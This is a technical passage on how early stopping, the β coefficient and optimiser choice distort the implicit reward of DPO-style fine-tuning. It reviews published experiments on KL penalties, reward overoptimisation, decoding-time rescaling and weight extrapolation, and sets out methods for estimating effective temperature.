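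Kruzhilov's account depends on the stopping tolerance to close this difference. The faster run reaches the tolerance first and slows down, and the slower one catches up. Conflicting labels would also close it, because with p below 1 both runs converge to u = log(p/(1 − p)) and to the same loss, whatever their speeds. The validation losses on UltraFeedback are consistent with the conflicting-labels explanation, since a single pair with p = 0.785 would settle at a loss of 0.52. That comparison is only suggestive, because a real dataset mixes easy and contested pairs.

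If both runs settle at the same implicit reward gaps, the run with half the β has twice the margins. Its KL would then be four times as large, as long as KL grows roughly as the square of the movement. The measured ratio of 2.9 to 4.1 fits this fairly well. For Ministral-3B, where the two values of β differ by a factor of three, the predicted ratio is 9 and the measured ratio was 6.2 to 8.0. The prediction is also 9 on HH-RLHF, but there it fails. Both HH-RLHF models moved more than 1 nat per token from the reference, which is too far for the quadratic rule, and their loss curves did not match closely either.

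The factor of 10 on HelpSteer3 is less certain. Kruzhilov estimated KL from eight responses to each of 256 prompts, and the run with the larger β ended at only 0.008 nats per token. At the first epoch, the same estimator returned −0.003 for that run, although a true KL can't be negative. The other run clearly moved further, but sampling error could change the ratio a lot.

Two SGD runs have the same implicit gaps throughout training only if they have the same ηβ², rather than the same ηβ. This holds for any number of pairs as long as log-ratios are linear in the weights, as in the feature model described earlier. Halving β would then require four times the learning rate, and every weight would move twice as far. Kruzhilov does not compare runs matched in this way.

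### The normalised loss and the effect of Adam

Kruzhilov proposes removing one of the two factors of β by dividing the loss by β, after subtracting its starting value:

(log(1 + exp(−βΔ)) − log 2) / β.

For any positive β, this loss has the same minimiser as the DPO loss, if one exists, but its slope with respect to Δ is −σ(−βΔ), which starts at −½ for every β. In the scalar equation, k becomes ηβg². A smaller β then no longer slows the early growth of Δ and only delays when the loss flattens. As β approaches zero, the loss becomes −Δ/2, which never flattens and pushes the margin up for as long as training continues.

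With SGD, the normalised loss at a learning rate of βη produces the same updates as the ordinary loss at η. Kruzhilov tested this on HelpSteer3 with eight pairs of seeds and found no significant difference in any benchmark score. Some differences between runs are visible only in the normalised loss. In a three-epoch version of the UltraFeedback comparison, its final training values were −17.5 at β = 0.01 and −9.0 at β = 0.02. Kruzhilov does not claim that the normalised loss trains better models than DPO with a well-chosen learning rate. Runs at β = 0 were less stable than the others.

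Most developers would not see the dead zone, because Adam largely cancels the factor of β in the gradient. The cancellation fails only when gradients are so small that the constant in Adam's denominator matters. From logged gradients, Kruzhilov estimates that at the start of training this constant halves the step at β ≈ 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback, and at β ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for a Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters on HH-RLHF. In experiments with AdamW, Qwen3-4B barely changed at β = 10⁻⁶ or below but learned clearly at 0.001, which is consistent with these estimates. At the usual values of 0.01 to 0.2, β has almost no effect on the size of the first steps.

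Adam also changes which runs are comparable. If it cancels the size of the gradient completely, Δ initially grows at a speed that does not depend on β, so u grows in proportion to ηβ. Adam runs should therefore be matched on ηβ, rather than on ηβ² as for SGD. Adam can also weaken the slowdown at large margins, because it partly scales a pair's gradient back up as the loss flattens and the gradient shrinks. On consistent labels, the implicit gap may then grow faster than the logarithmic rate in the scalar equation.

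All of Kruzhilov's experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, 33 million parameters in the case of Qwen3-4B. The models had between 2.7 and 4 billion parameters, and several settings were run with only one or two seeds. The factor of β in the gradient follows from the loss and would apply to any model trained with SGD, but the position of the peak and the KL ratios may differ for larger models or full fine-tuning.

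### Many comparisons at once

In a real dataset, training on one pair changes the margins of others. Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, derive how this happens for a model that answers with a single token. They train only the last layer, which turns the model's internal representation of a prompt (its embedding) into token probabilities. The implicit gap of pair j then grows, per unit of cumulative step size, at the rate

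β² × the average over training pairs i of σ(−u_i) × A_ij × E_ij.

E_ij is the dot product of the two prompts' embeddings, which measures their similarity. A_ij is 2 if the two pairs have the same preferred and rejected responses, −2 if these are reversed, and 0 if the pairs have no response in common. The factor β² is the same as in the scalar equation. Im and Li remark that slower growth at small β is consistent with a small β allowing more freedom, because the weights have to move further to lower the loss by the same amount.

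The formula also shows how labels can conflict even when each pair has only one label. Suppose a group of prompts have nearly identical embeddings and the same two possible answers, and a share p of the labels favour the first answer. At the start every σ(−u_i) is ½, so the opposing labels partly cancel and the group's margin grows in proportion to 2p − 1, as it does early in the single-pair equation. A model flexible enough to tell the prompts apart could later fit each label separately, and the margins would again grow without limit.

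Im and Li use these dynamics to study runs that stop while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. Their theorem assumes K concepts, such as personality traits, each with one cluster of prompts that express it and one that express its opposite. Each cluster contributes Q training examples, all with the same preferred and rejected answers. The theorem also assumes that the embeddings have at most 5Q dimensions and share a common component, that the concept directions are mutually perpendicular, and that the variation within each cluster is small. Finally, no answer token may appear in too many clusters.

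Under these conditions, with high probability, every training pair's implicit gap lies between β²S/(8K) and 5β²S/K until the cumulative step size S reaches 0.22K/β². At that point every gap is between 0.027 and 1.10, so a finite run has ranked every training pair correctly. With β = 0.1, reaching that point takes a cumulative step size of about 22 for one concept (K = 1) and 350 for 16. Halving β would multiply both by four.

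The theorem guarantees the sign of each gap but bounds its size only loosely. The upper bound is 40 times the lower one, so two equally unanimous pairs could have very different implicit gaps, though the actual differences may be much smaller.

Im and Li also bound the share of new examples, drawn from the same clusters, that the model ranks wrongly. In its simplified form, the bound is 2KQ² exp(−Q^¼/6). Even for a single concept, it stays above 1, and is therefore uninformative, until each cluster has more than five billion examples. They give a tighter version in an appendix. The theorem explains why a short run can generalise when the data are well separated, but the simplified bound doesn't predict the accuracy of a real run.

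To test the predicted trend, they fine-tuned all the parameters of a Llama-2 model on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 personas from Anthropic's persona dataset, which has 500 statements for and 500 against each trait. A typical prompt asks whether the model would say a given statement, and the preferred answer is yes or no. With more personas, the average implicit gap grew more slowly over the same number of steps, on both training and test statements. In Llama-2-7B, the average embedding similarity between different personas was close to zero after they removed the shared component, which supports the assumption that the concepts are perpendicular.

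Other assumptions fit the experiments less well. Llama-2-7B's embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, so the condition on dimensions requires at least 820 examples per cluster, more than the dataset has. The personas also appear to share the same yes-or-no answers, whereas the theorem requires each concept to have its own set. The results therefore support the direction of the effect under full fine-tuning, but not the theorem's constants. For multi-token responses, Im and Li derive a similar but longer formula and prove no guarantee.

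Real datasets also violate the assumption that every concept has the same number of examples. Suppose that 900 training pairs concern politeness and 100 concern accuracy, that all the labels agree, and that the embeddings are equally similar within each group and perpendicular between groups. Im and Li's formula implies that the politeness margin initially grows nine times as fast as the accuracy margin. If training stops during this early phase, the implicit reward puts nine times as much weight on politeness as on accuracy, although the raters were unanimous about both.

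## Experiments comparing early stopping with a KL penalty

Experiments that compare early stopping with a KL penalty usually plot a quality score against KL divergence from the reference model. If both methods fall on the same curve, a developer who cares only about that score can use either one. The overlap doesn't show that the methods produce the same policy, which matters when inferring an implicit reward from an early-stopped run.

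### What the training reward reveals at equal KL

The reward used in training allows a stricter test. On the penalised objective, any policy π scores β × KL(π ‖ π*) below the regularised optimum π*. Suppose that a stopped policy π has the same KL from the reference model as π*. The penalty terms then cancel, which leaves

E_π*[r] − E_π[r] = β × KL(π ‖ π*).

The optimum's average reward minus the stopped policy's, divided by β, equals the KL from the stopped policy to the optimum. If the two rewards are equal, the policies are identical. With many prompts and a single β, this equation holds for averages over the prompts, so the two policies' KL from the reference model only has to match on average.

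At step 5, the ordinary gradient run in the three-answer example had an expected reward of 0.90 and a KL of 0.394 nats. The regularised optimum with the same KL has β = 0.77 and an expected reward of 1.03. The difference in expected reward is 0.125 before rounding, and dividing it by β shows that the stopped policy is 0.16 nats from the optimum.

Small distortions are much harder to detect this way. The hypothetical run with a distorted implicit reward, which stopped at probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, trails the optimum with the same KL by about 0.0004. An experimenter would need nearly 18 million sampled responses from each policy for that difference to be twice its standard error.

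The identity also assumes that the penalised run has converged. If it hasn't, write π₁ for the penalised policy and π₂ for a stopped policy with the same KL. Then

E_π₁[r] − E_π₂[r] = β × (KL(π₂ ‖ π*) − KL(π₁ ‖ π*)).

A positive lead still shows that the penalised policy is closer to the optimum than the stopped one. The lead divided by β becomes a lower bound on the stopped policy's distance from the optimum.

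### The gold-reward experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared early stopping with a KL penalty in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. They held out a tenth of the pairs and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then used PPO to optimise a language model against the score of one of these smaller models, the proxy reward.

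Without a KL penalty, the gold reward first rose and then fell as the language model moved away from its starting point. With d for the square root of the KL, a good fit to the gold reward was

d × (a − b log d),

where a and b are constants for a given proxy. This curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gold reward is b × d. Larger proxies had a smaller b and about the same a, so their peaks came later and were higher.

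Gao and his co-authors tested the penalty by varying the KL coefficient, using a language model and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. The curves of gold reward against KL overlapped. Penalised runs levelled off at a lower KL, but stopping an unpenalised run at that KL would have given the same gold reward. The proxy reward, however, was higher in penalised runs at the same KL.

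The difference in proxy reward shows that the two methods produced different policies, whether or not the penalised runs had converged. Estimating how far apart the policies were requires the lead in proxy reward and β to be in the same units, but the published proxy scores are on a scale that the experimenters set after training. If the lead were 0.1 in training units and β were 0.02, for example, the stopped policy would be at least 5 nats from the regularised optimum. It would also be simple to measure the distance directly, by sampling responses from the stopped policy and averaging the difference between their log-probabilities under the two policies.

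Gao and his co-authors treat early stopping and the KL penalty as equivalent in their setting when they apply Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian interpretation to unpenalised runs. The gold curves support this equivalence only for gold reward. The Bayesian result describes the probability of every response, and the difference in proxy reward is evidence that the two methods do not give responses the same probabilities.

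### How policies can differ and still tie on gold reward

If the proxy reward is the gold reward plus an error, a tie on gold reward means the penalised runs' entire lead in proxy reward came from the error. These runs found more of the responses that the proxy overrated, possibly because they took many more steps to reach the same KL. The extra steps would make no difference on the ideal mirror-descent path, but with ordinary gradients they give the model time to learn low-variance features.

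The feature model from earlier shows how this could happen. Take two uncorrelated, normally distributed features with variances of 1 and 0.01, and let the proxy give them weights of 0.1 and 1. A change of one standard deviation in either feature changes the proxy reward by 0.1. At β = 0.1, the regularised optimum has a KL of 1 nat, half from each feature. An unpenalised run reaches 1 nat at a cumulative step size of about 14, almost entirely by changing the high-variance feature. Suppose the gold reward gives the high-variance feature the same weight as the proxy does, but possibly gives the low-variance feature a smaller one.

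| Run with a KL of 1 nat | Cumulative step size | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in gold reward if the low-variance feature is worthless | Gain in gold reward if it has 42% of the proxy's weight | Gain in gold reward if the proxy is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, stopped early | 14 | 0.143 | 0.141 | 0.142 | 0.143 |
| β = 0.1, nearly converged | more than 4,600 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.142 | 0.200 |

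The proxy lead of 0.057 corresponds to a KL of 0.57 nats between the two policies. The two policies earn the same gold reward only if the proxy overrates the low-variance feature by a particular amount. Early stopping does better if the feature is worthless, and the penalty does better if the proxy is accurate. The overlap Gao et al. observed may therefore depend on how their proxy was wrong, which would fit their warning that the result could be sensitive to hyperparameters.

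By the same reasoning, the two methods' results should begin to differ as the proxy improves. If the proxy equals the gold reward, a converged penalised run has the highest gold reward possible at its KL, and a stopped run can match it only by reaching the same policy. Training on mathematics problems with an automatic checker comes close to this case if the checker rarely makes mistakes. A penalty could then outperform early stopping at equal KL, but only if the run is long enough to get near the optimum.

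In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues also infer from the proxy scores that penalised runs learn a different policy, but they expect the difference to matter little in practice. They are mainly concerned with how a fine-tuned model generalises, which they regard as largely separate from how much reward it earns.

A second comparison in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments shows that KL alone does not determine gold reward. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. This gives a KL of log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to push it past its peak. Gao et al. conclude that KL is a poor way to compare how much different methods optimise, because some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting reward, and small, well-targeted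 changes can have large effects. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though PPO reached a higher peak.

### Checkpoints and coefficients in DPO, IPO and SLiC

Direct methods such as DPO have no separate proxy reward, so the identity cannot be checked against measured scores. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, compared models by win rate instead. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged the results against the summaries in the dataset. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, whose loss stops widening the implicit reward gap between the two responses in a pair once the gap reaches 1. For each method and model size, they trained with seven values of β for one epoch (a single pass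 through the data) and evaluated four intermediate checkpoints and the final model.

Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased, as gold reward had under PPO. Models with a small β, and so a loose KL budget, mostly did best after about a quarter of the epoch, and then their win rates fell while their KL kept rising. With so few checkpoints, the true peak could be somewhat earlier or later. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL than the larger ones at the same settings and began to overoptimise almost immediately. IPO kept KL lower than the other methods did at the same β, and the win rate of the largest model trained with IPO fell little or not at all.

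Given these results, a developer could avoid the decline by stopping a small-β run early or by training with a larger β to the end. The two methods are equivalent only if the intermediate checkpoints of small-β runs fall on the same curve as the final models of large-β runs. Rafailov and colleagues fitted Gao, Schulman and Hilton's formula, with win rate in place of gold reward. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in the square root of KL fitted about as well. None of these formulas contains a term for β or training time, so a good overall fit could hide a systematic difference between stopped and completed runs. A clearer test would be to fit the curve to final models only and check whether the intermediate checkpoints lie consistently above or below it.

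Even if all the points fell on the same curve, the policies could differ, because an early-stopped DPO run compresses large margins more than small ones. Choosing β so that the early-stopped run has the same KL as a completed run would not undo this compression.

Rafailov and colleagues found that adding a penalty on response length to DPO shifted the relationship between KL and win rate for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, although win rates still declined at high KL. Two runs with the same KL can therefore differ in quality if they learned different features.

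Training DPO to convergence does not always produce the regularised optimum that the KL penalty defines, because DPO on a finite dataset may have many solutions. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses and two labels that rank the first two responses in opposite orders. If the reference model gives those two responses equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the fine-tuned model does too. The fine-tuned model could give each of them a probability of one half, or put almost all its probability on the third response, which no rater has judged. In a small simulated task with a single preference, all three methods gave substantial probability to sequences outside the training data. The final policy therefore depends on the path of training as well as on β.

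Developers also can't rely on the usual training statistics to find the best stopping point. Within each model size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between win rate and how accurately the implicit reward ranked preference pairs. Training loss was a similarly poor guide.

### Rescaling the log-ratio during generation

If early stopping causes only an error of scale, multiplying the log-ratio by one number should turn the stopped policy into the one that longer training would have produced. For a multiplier λ, the rescaled policy is

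π_λ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × (π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))^λ.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* that if π is the regularised optimum for β, then π_λ is the optimum for β/λ. In the three-answer example, λ = 2 turns the mirror-descent policy at step 5 into the optimum for β = 1.

Rescaling the log-ratios cannot correct a distortion in their relative sizes. At step 5, the ordinary gradient run gives the best answer, C, a probability of 7.2 per cent. Rescaling with λ = 2 lowers this to 5.8 per cent, because C's log-ratio is lower than B's and rescaling widens the gap. Expected reward rises to 1.03, but the rescaled policy has a KL of 0.80 nats, whereas the regularised optimum achieves about the same reward at 0.394 nats.

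The formula also requires a sum over all possible responses, so Liu and colleagues apply it one token at a time. For each token, the method adds λ times the fine-tuned model's raw scores to 1 − λ times the reference model's raw scores, then converts the result into probabilities. Generation takes about twice as much computation because both models have to run. The method is approximate because rescaling each token separately ignores how good the later continuations are. In the example, suppose the first token is either A or "not A". Starting from the optimum for β = 1, the method with λ = 2 gives probabilities of 0.121, 0.428 and 0.451, compared with 0.101, 0.437 and 0.461 at the exact optimum for β = 0.5.

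In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a T5-Large model to summarise Reddit posts with β = 0.1. They then rescaled it with multipliers from 0.5 to 10, which correspond to β from 0.2 to 0.01, and trained separate models at those values of β for comparison. PaLM 2, a larger language model, judged summaries of 1,000 posts. The rescaled and retrained models had similar win rates, even at multipliers well above 1. In both sets, a β below 0.1 gave better summaries.

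The rescaled and retrained models' log-probabilities agreed less well. Liu and colleagues measured how often each model gave a higher average log-probability per token to the summary that human raters preferred. The two models had similar accuracy for small λ, but the gap grew as λ increased. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the approximation failing when λ is above 1. As in the gold-reward experiment, a more direct measurement showed a difference that was not visible in the scores for generated text.

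The comparison models may not have finished training, which could add to the gap. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 should multiply the log-ratios by 10 if both runs converge. On the mirror-descent path with a step size of 0.1, the same change multiplies them by only 1.5 after 100 steps and by about 6 after 1,000. A retrained model may therefore have moved much less than its nominal β implies, whereas rescaling the log-ratios by 10 always applies the full factor. The experiment does not separate this effect from the approximation error, and it does not rescale runs that were deliberately stopped early.

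Large multipliers also amplify random errors in the log-ratio. If a token's log-ratio is too high by 0.3, a multiplier of 10 increases the error to 3 nats, which raises the token's odds by a factor of 20. Liu and colleagues saw text become incoherent at high multipliers. For example, they trained a model to rewrite lists of arguments without adding claims. It did this well at λ = 2, but at λ = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray characters.

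### Extrapolating from partly trained models

Extrapolating a model's weights tests early-stopped runs more directly. The method takes the fine-tuned weights and adds α times their change since the start of fine-tuning. If log-ratios are linear in the weights, as in the feature model, this multiplies every log-ratio by 1 + α. Unlike mixing two models' scores, it produces a single model and does not slow down generation.

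Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, applied it to DPO models they had trained on different shares of UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 preference pairs. The models all started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and used the same training settings, so those trained on less data also took fewer steps. They used a separate reward model to choose α for each one. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, adjusted for response length. The starting model scored 8.7 per cent.

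| Share of the data | Win rate before extrapolation | Win rate after extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 12.9% | 21.3% |
| 40% | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| 100% | 17.3% | 20.2% |

Zheng and colleagues found that an extrapolated model trained on 20 per cent of the data beat a model trained on the full dataset without extrapolation. This supports the idea that a short run can find a useful direction but move too little along it. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same ordering for a model trained for 20 per cent of the steps.

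The full table fits a pure change of scale less well. If all five runs lay on one path of regularised optima, extrapolation with the best α would take each to the same best model, and their win rates would be equal apart from noise. After extrapolation, however, the win rates range from 14.7 to 21.3 per cent. Small datasets give a less accurate direction, and the shortest runs also need the largest extrapolations, where the linear approximation is least reliable. These effects could explain the low scores with 5 and 10 per cent of the data, but not why the model with 40 per cent gained less than the one with 20 per cent.

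Zheng and colleagues suspect that the longer run had learned to favour long responses. In the training data, preferred responses average 319 tokens and rejected ones 277. Even a small α made the 40 per cent model's responses much longer. The stronger evidence that its direction was worse is that its best reward-model score across all values of α was lower than the 20 per cent model's. The increase in length alone does not show this, because a model further along the same path would need a smaller α to reach a given length.

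Another experiment kept the data at 20 per cent and increased either the learning rate or the number of epochs. Both changes raised the cumulative step size and improved the reward-model score before extrapolation, but the best scores after extrapolation were lower than those of the original run. The extra training had therefore changed both the overall scale of the weight changes and their relative sizes, and no choice of α could correct the relative sizes.

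Zheng and colleagues also extrapolated twelve publicly available models and improved the length-adjusted win rate of every one, by up to 4.5 percentage points. They conclude that developers had not trained most of these models optimally for human preferences. We can't tell from the gains whether the developers used too few steps or too large a β, since on the ideal path both produce the same policy.

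## Using a reward read from an early-stopped model

Early stopping harms some uses of an implicit reward more than others. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish inferring a reward to imitate an agent from inferring one to understand its objective. For imitation, the reward only has to help the imitation, whether or not it matches the agent's real objective, while understanding the objective requires a faithful reward. In both cases the inference depends on a behavioural model, an assumption about how the policy follows from the reward. For the implicit reward, this assumption is that the policy is the regularised optimum for the nominal β, which an early-stopped run violates.

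Errors that early stopping introduces into the implicit reward do not matter if the goal is only to imitate the stopped model. Training a fresh copy of the reference model on that reward to convergence, with the same β, reproduces the stopped policy, because the policy is the regularised optimum for its own implicit reward. This holds however badly stopping distorted the reward, so successful imitation is not evidence that the recovered reward is right.

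### What a wrong scale changes

In the penalised run described earlier, with a nominal β of 0.1, the implicit reward after 10 steps is 0.096 times its true size. If the true reward gap between two responses is 2, raters prefer the better one in 88 per cent of comparisons. The implicit gap is 0.19, which still ranks the two responses correctly but implies that raters would prefer the better one in only 55 per cent of comparisons.

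Adding a second reward can reverse the decision. Suppose a safety score, on the correct scale, favours the second response by 0.5. The true total still favours the first response by 1.5, but the total computed with the implicit reward favours the second by 0.31.

Comparisons between models also fail. After 100 steps, the same run has an implicit gap of 1.27 for the same two responses. An analyst who compared the two checkpoints without knowing their step counts might conclude that they came from different developers, one of whom had rewarded the better response 6.6 times as strongly as the other.

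When the scale varies from prompt to prompt, as it does under GRPO, comparisons across prompts also fail. In the earlier GRPO example at S = 0.1, a developer who kept only the pairs with large implicit gaps would fill the dataset with hard prompts.

| Use | One wrong scale for all prompts | A different scale for each prompt | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking responses to one prompt | safe | safe | can fail |
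| Comparing the sizes of two gaps on one prompt | safe | safe | can fail |
| Comparing gaps on different prompts | safe | can fail | can fail |
| Predicting how often raters choose a response | fails | fails | can fail |
| Adding a second reward | can fail | can fail | can fail |
| Comparing the rewards of two models | can fail | can fail | can fail |

If the only error is one wrong scale, multiplying by the effective temperature instead of the nominal β repairs every use in the table.

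### Three estimates of the effective temperature

To estimate the slope, you need the training reward. For each prompt, you sample several responses from the reference model and record each response's reward and log-ratio. You then subtract each quantity's average for that prompt and fit a straight line that predicts the log-ratio from the reward. The effective temperature is one over the slope.

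The KL estimate is the β whose regularised optimum has the same KL divergence as the stopped model. The stopped model's KL can be measured from its own samples, and the optimum's KL can be computed from reference-model samples and their rewards. If each reference sample is weighted by exp(r/β), the weighted average reward is the optimum's expected reward, and the average weight is Z. The optimum's KL is then its expected reward divided by β, minus log Z, and one adjusts β until the two KLs match. At low β, a few samples carry most of the weight, so the estimate becomes unreliable. For small movements, β is approximately the reward's standard deviation divided by √(2 × KL).

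The label estimate uses held-out comparisons, so it does not need the training reward. It finds the multiplier T that minimises the average of −log σ(TΔ), where Δ is the preference margin. This is logistic regression with a single coefficient. If the true gaps are about 1, a thousand labels give a standard error of about 7 per cent. The comparisons must be held out because, if the model ranks all its training pairs correctly, fitting T on those pairs would push it towards infinity.

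On the ideal path, the log-ratio is r/T plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, and all three estimates agree. The fitted slope is exactly 1/T. The policy is optimal for β = T, and no other β gives the same KL. TΔ is the true reward gap, so σ(TΔ) is the true probability of the rater's choice, and no other multiplier of Δ predicts the labels better on average.

The next table applies the estimates to the three-answer example, assuming Bradley–Terry raters and unlimited samples from the reference model. The hypothetical distorted run is the one that stopped at probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10.

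| Policy | Slope estimate | KL estimate | Label estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent, step 5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Ordinary gradient, step 1 | 3.00 | 2.78 | 2.32 |
| Ordinary gradient, step 5 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Hypothetical distorted run | 1.93 | 1.96 | 1.91 |

### What disagreement reveals

When the policy has moved only a little, the size of the disagreement measures the distortion. The KL is then about half the variance of the log-ratio. Write s_r and s_ℓ for the standard deviations of the reward and the log-ratio among responses to a prompt, and ρ for the correlation between them. The estimates are approximately

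- slope: s_r / (ρ s_ℓ)
- KL: s_r / s_ℓ
- labels: ρ s_r / s_ℓ

The ratio of the label estimate to the slope estimate is therefore about ρ². After one ordinary gradient step, ρ² is 0.79 and the ratio is 0.77. By step 5 the policy has moved too far for the approximation to hold, and the KL estimate is the largest of the three.

These formulas also explain why drift unrelated to the reward makes the estimates differ. If a model gradually writes longer answers even though length isn't rewarded, s_ℓ and the KL rise, so the KL estimate falls. The slope estimate stays the same because movement uncorrelated with the reward doesn't affect the fitted line. The label estimate falls the most because its predictor contains more noise.

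If only the label estimate differs, the estimates may be in different units. Suppose a developer divides the rewards in the example by their standard deviation of 0.59 before training, and the run stops at the same policy as mirror descent at step 5. The slope and KL estimates both become 3.39, in units of the rescaled reward, while the label estimate stays at 2.00, in units where a gap of 1 means that raters agree 73 per cent of the time. The label estimate would also differ from the other two if the reward model didn't match raters' preferences, and changing the units would not fix that.

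Agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they can agree even when different pairs of answers need different multipliers. In the hypothetical distorted run, the estimates lie within 3 per cent of one another, although the correct multiplier ranges from 1.86 to 2.26 across pairs. The problem is more serious in the feature model. At S = 30 and β = 0.1, with equal true weights, all three estimates are close to 0.106, which is about right for the common feature, but the rare feature needs a multiplier of 3.38. The rare feature contributes so little variance that it barely affects any of the estimates.

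A more thorough test is to repeat the slope or label estimate on selected subsets, such as pairs that differ in whether a citation is correct but are similar in length and tone. Separate estimates for easy and hard prompts would also show the different scales that GRPO produces.

### Comparing checkpoints

A developer without rewards or labels can still check for a distorted implicit reward by comparing two checkpoints of the same run. If both lie on the path of regularised optima, the later checkpoint's log-ratios are a fixed multiple of the earlier one's, up to a constant for each prompt. If the multiple differs between responses, at least one checkpoint's implicit reward is distorted.

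Log-ratios that grow in proportion may still be distorted, because early distortion also grows in proportion. In the ordinary gradient run, B's lead over A grows from 0.463 after one step to 0.936 after two, and C's deficit against B grows from 0.115 to 0.228. Both gaps double almost exactly, yet both checkpoints rank the best answer below the second-best. The policy barely changes between the steps, so the second gradient points in nearly the same wrong direction as the first. In the feature model without a penalty, the log-ratios stay proportional as long as the variances stay fixed, even though the two features' effective temperatures differ by a factor of 100.

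Real runs show this kind of steady growth. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check replaces the reward model. They took reasoning traces written by the starting model and measured how each token's log-probability changed over training. Across 13 settings, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and three algorithms including GRPO, a straight line fit the change well for most tokens, typically with an R² near 0.8. The log-probabilities of "wait" and "but", for example, rose steadily. The pattern held when they raised the learning rate tenfold and when they replaced AdamW with plain gradient descent.

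Wang and colleagues' explanation for the straight lines also gives a reason to expect distortion in the reward read from the model. The reward for a whole response is a noisy signal about any one token, so training mainly reinforces patterns that occur often in successful responses. They prove that, while the weights stay close to their starting values, the GRPO gradient stays close to a fixed direction, which is the average gradient of the log-probability over responses that were successful at the start. A common pattern contributes more to that average than a rare one of equal value, so steady growth along this direction does not show that the log-ratio is proportional to the reward.

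A high R² against the step number also doesn't establish that log-ratios at different checkpoints are proportional. In the feature model at β = 0.1, the common feature has reached 95 per cent of its final weight by S = 30, yet a straight line fits its whole path with an R² of 0.88. The rare feature's path is almost perfectly straight. Between S = 15 and S = 30, the common feature's weight grows by a factor of 1.22 and the rare feature's by 1.98. Plotting one checkpoint's log-ratios against the other's would reveal this difference, which fitting a separate line for each token would miss.

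Comparing checkpoints is most informative when they are far apart. Between steps 1 and 20 of the ordinary gradient run, B's lead over A grows by a factor of 5.6, while C goes from behind B to well ahead of it. This shows that at least one of the checkpoints is distorted, but we need a reward or labels to find out which.

### Response length and the KL budget

In the summarisation experiments described earlier, Rafailov and colleagues tested how much of the implicit reward reflects length. For each model size and checkpoint they sampled responses to held-out prompts and fitted

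log-ratio = γ × response length + error.

Length explained far more of the variation in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter ones. At every size, it explained more when the KL budget was small. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity or a limited KL budget relies more on simple features.

Multiplying every log-ratio by the same number leaves R² unchanged, so a scale error cannot produce these differences in R². The trend with KL fits the feature model, in which common, high-variance features are learned first and rarer ones later. But the KL budget depended on both β and the checkpoint, so the trend cannot be attributed to early stopping alone.

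The regression is also biased towards finding an effect of length. The responses are sampled from the fine-tuned model, so the expected log-ratio of each token is a KL divergence, which is never negative. Longer responses therefore tend to have larger total log-ratios even if training did not reward length. This bias should grow with the KL, but the measured dependence on length was stronger at low KL, so the bias does not explain the trend.

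The implicit reward would still depend somewhat on length at convergence. If raters favour longer summaries, the converged reward should be higher for them too. Measuring the part that comes from stopping early would require comparing how strongly the implicit reward and the labels depend on length, and checking whether the difference shrinks as training continues.

The level of the implicit reward also depends on training length. Developers usually train the reference model on the preferred responses before DPO. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the average log-ratio of preferred responses is then approximately −KL(π_ref ‖ π), so it is negative and falls as the model moves away from the reference. A negative implicit reward therefore does not mean a response is bad, and a fixed cut-off would reject more good responses at later checkpoints.

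### Accuracy and win rate

The most common test of an implicit reward is its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. Rafailov and colleagues found no clear link between this accuracy and win rate among models of the same size.

A change in the scale of the implicit reward would be enough to produce this result. Along the ideal path, the ranking of responses never changes, so accuracy stays constant, but the policy keeps changing and its win rate can rise and then fall. The lack of a clear link between accuracy and win rate is therefore not evidence that the implicit reward is distorted.

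Rafailov and colleagues offer another explanation, which would also apply to converged runs. If each token is an action, the value of a partial response depends on a sum over every possible next token, including tokens that never appear at that point in the training data. When β is small, the largest term dominates the sum, so a few overestimates can push the model toward bad tokens. The implicit reward might then rank the dataset's pairs well even though the model writes poor text.

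### Generalisation to new data

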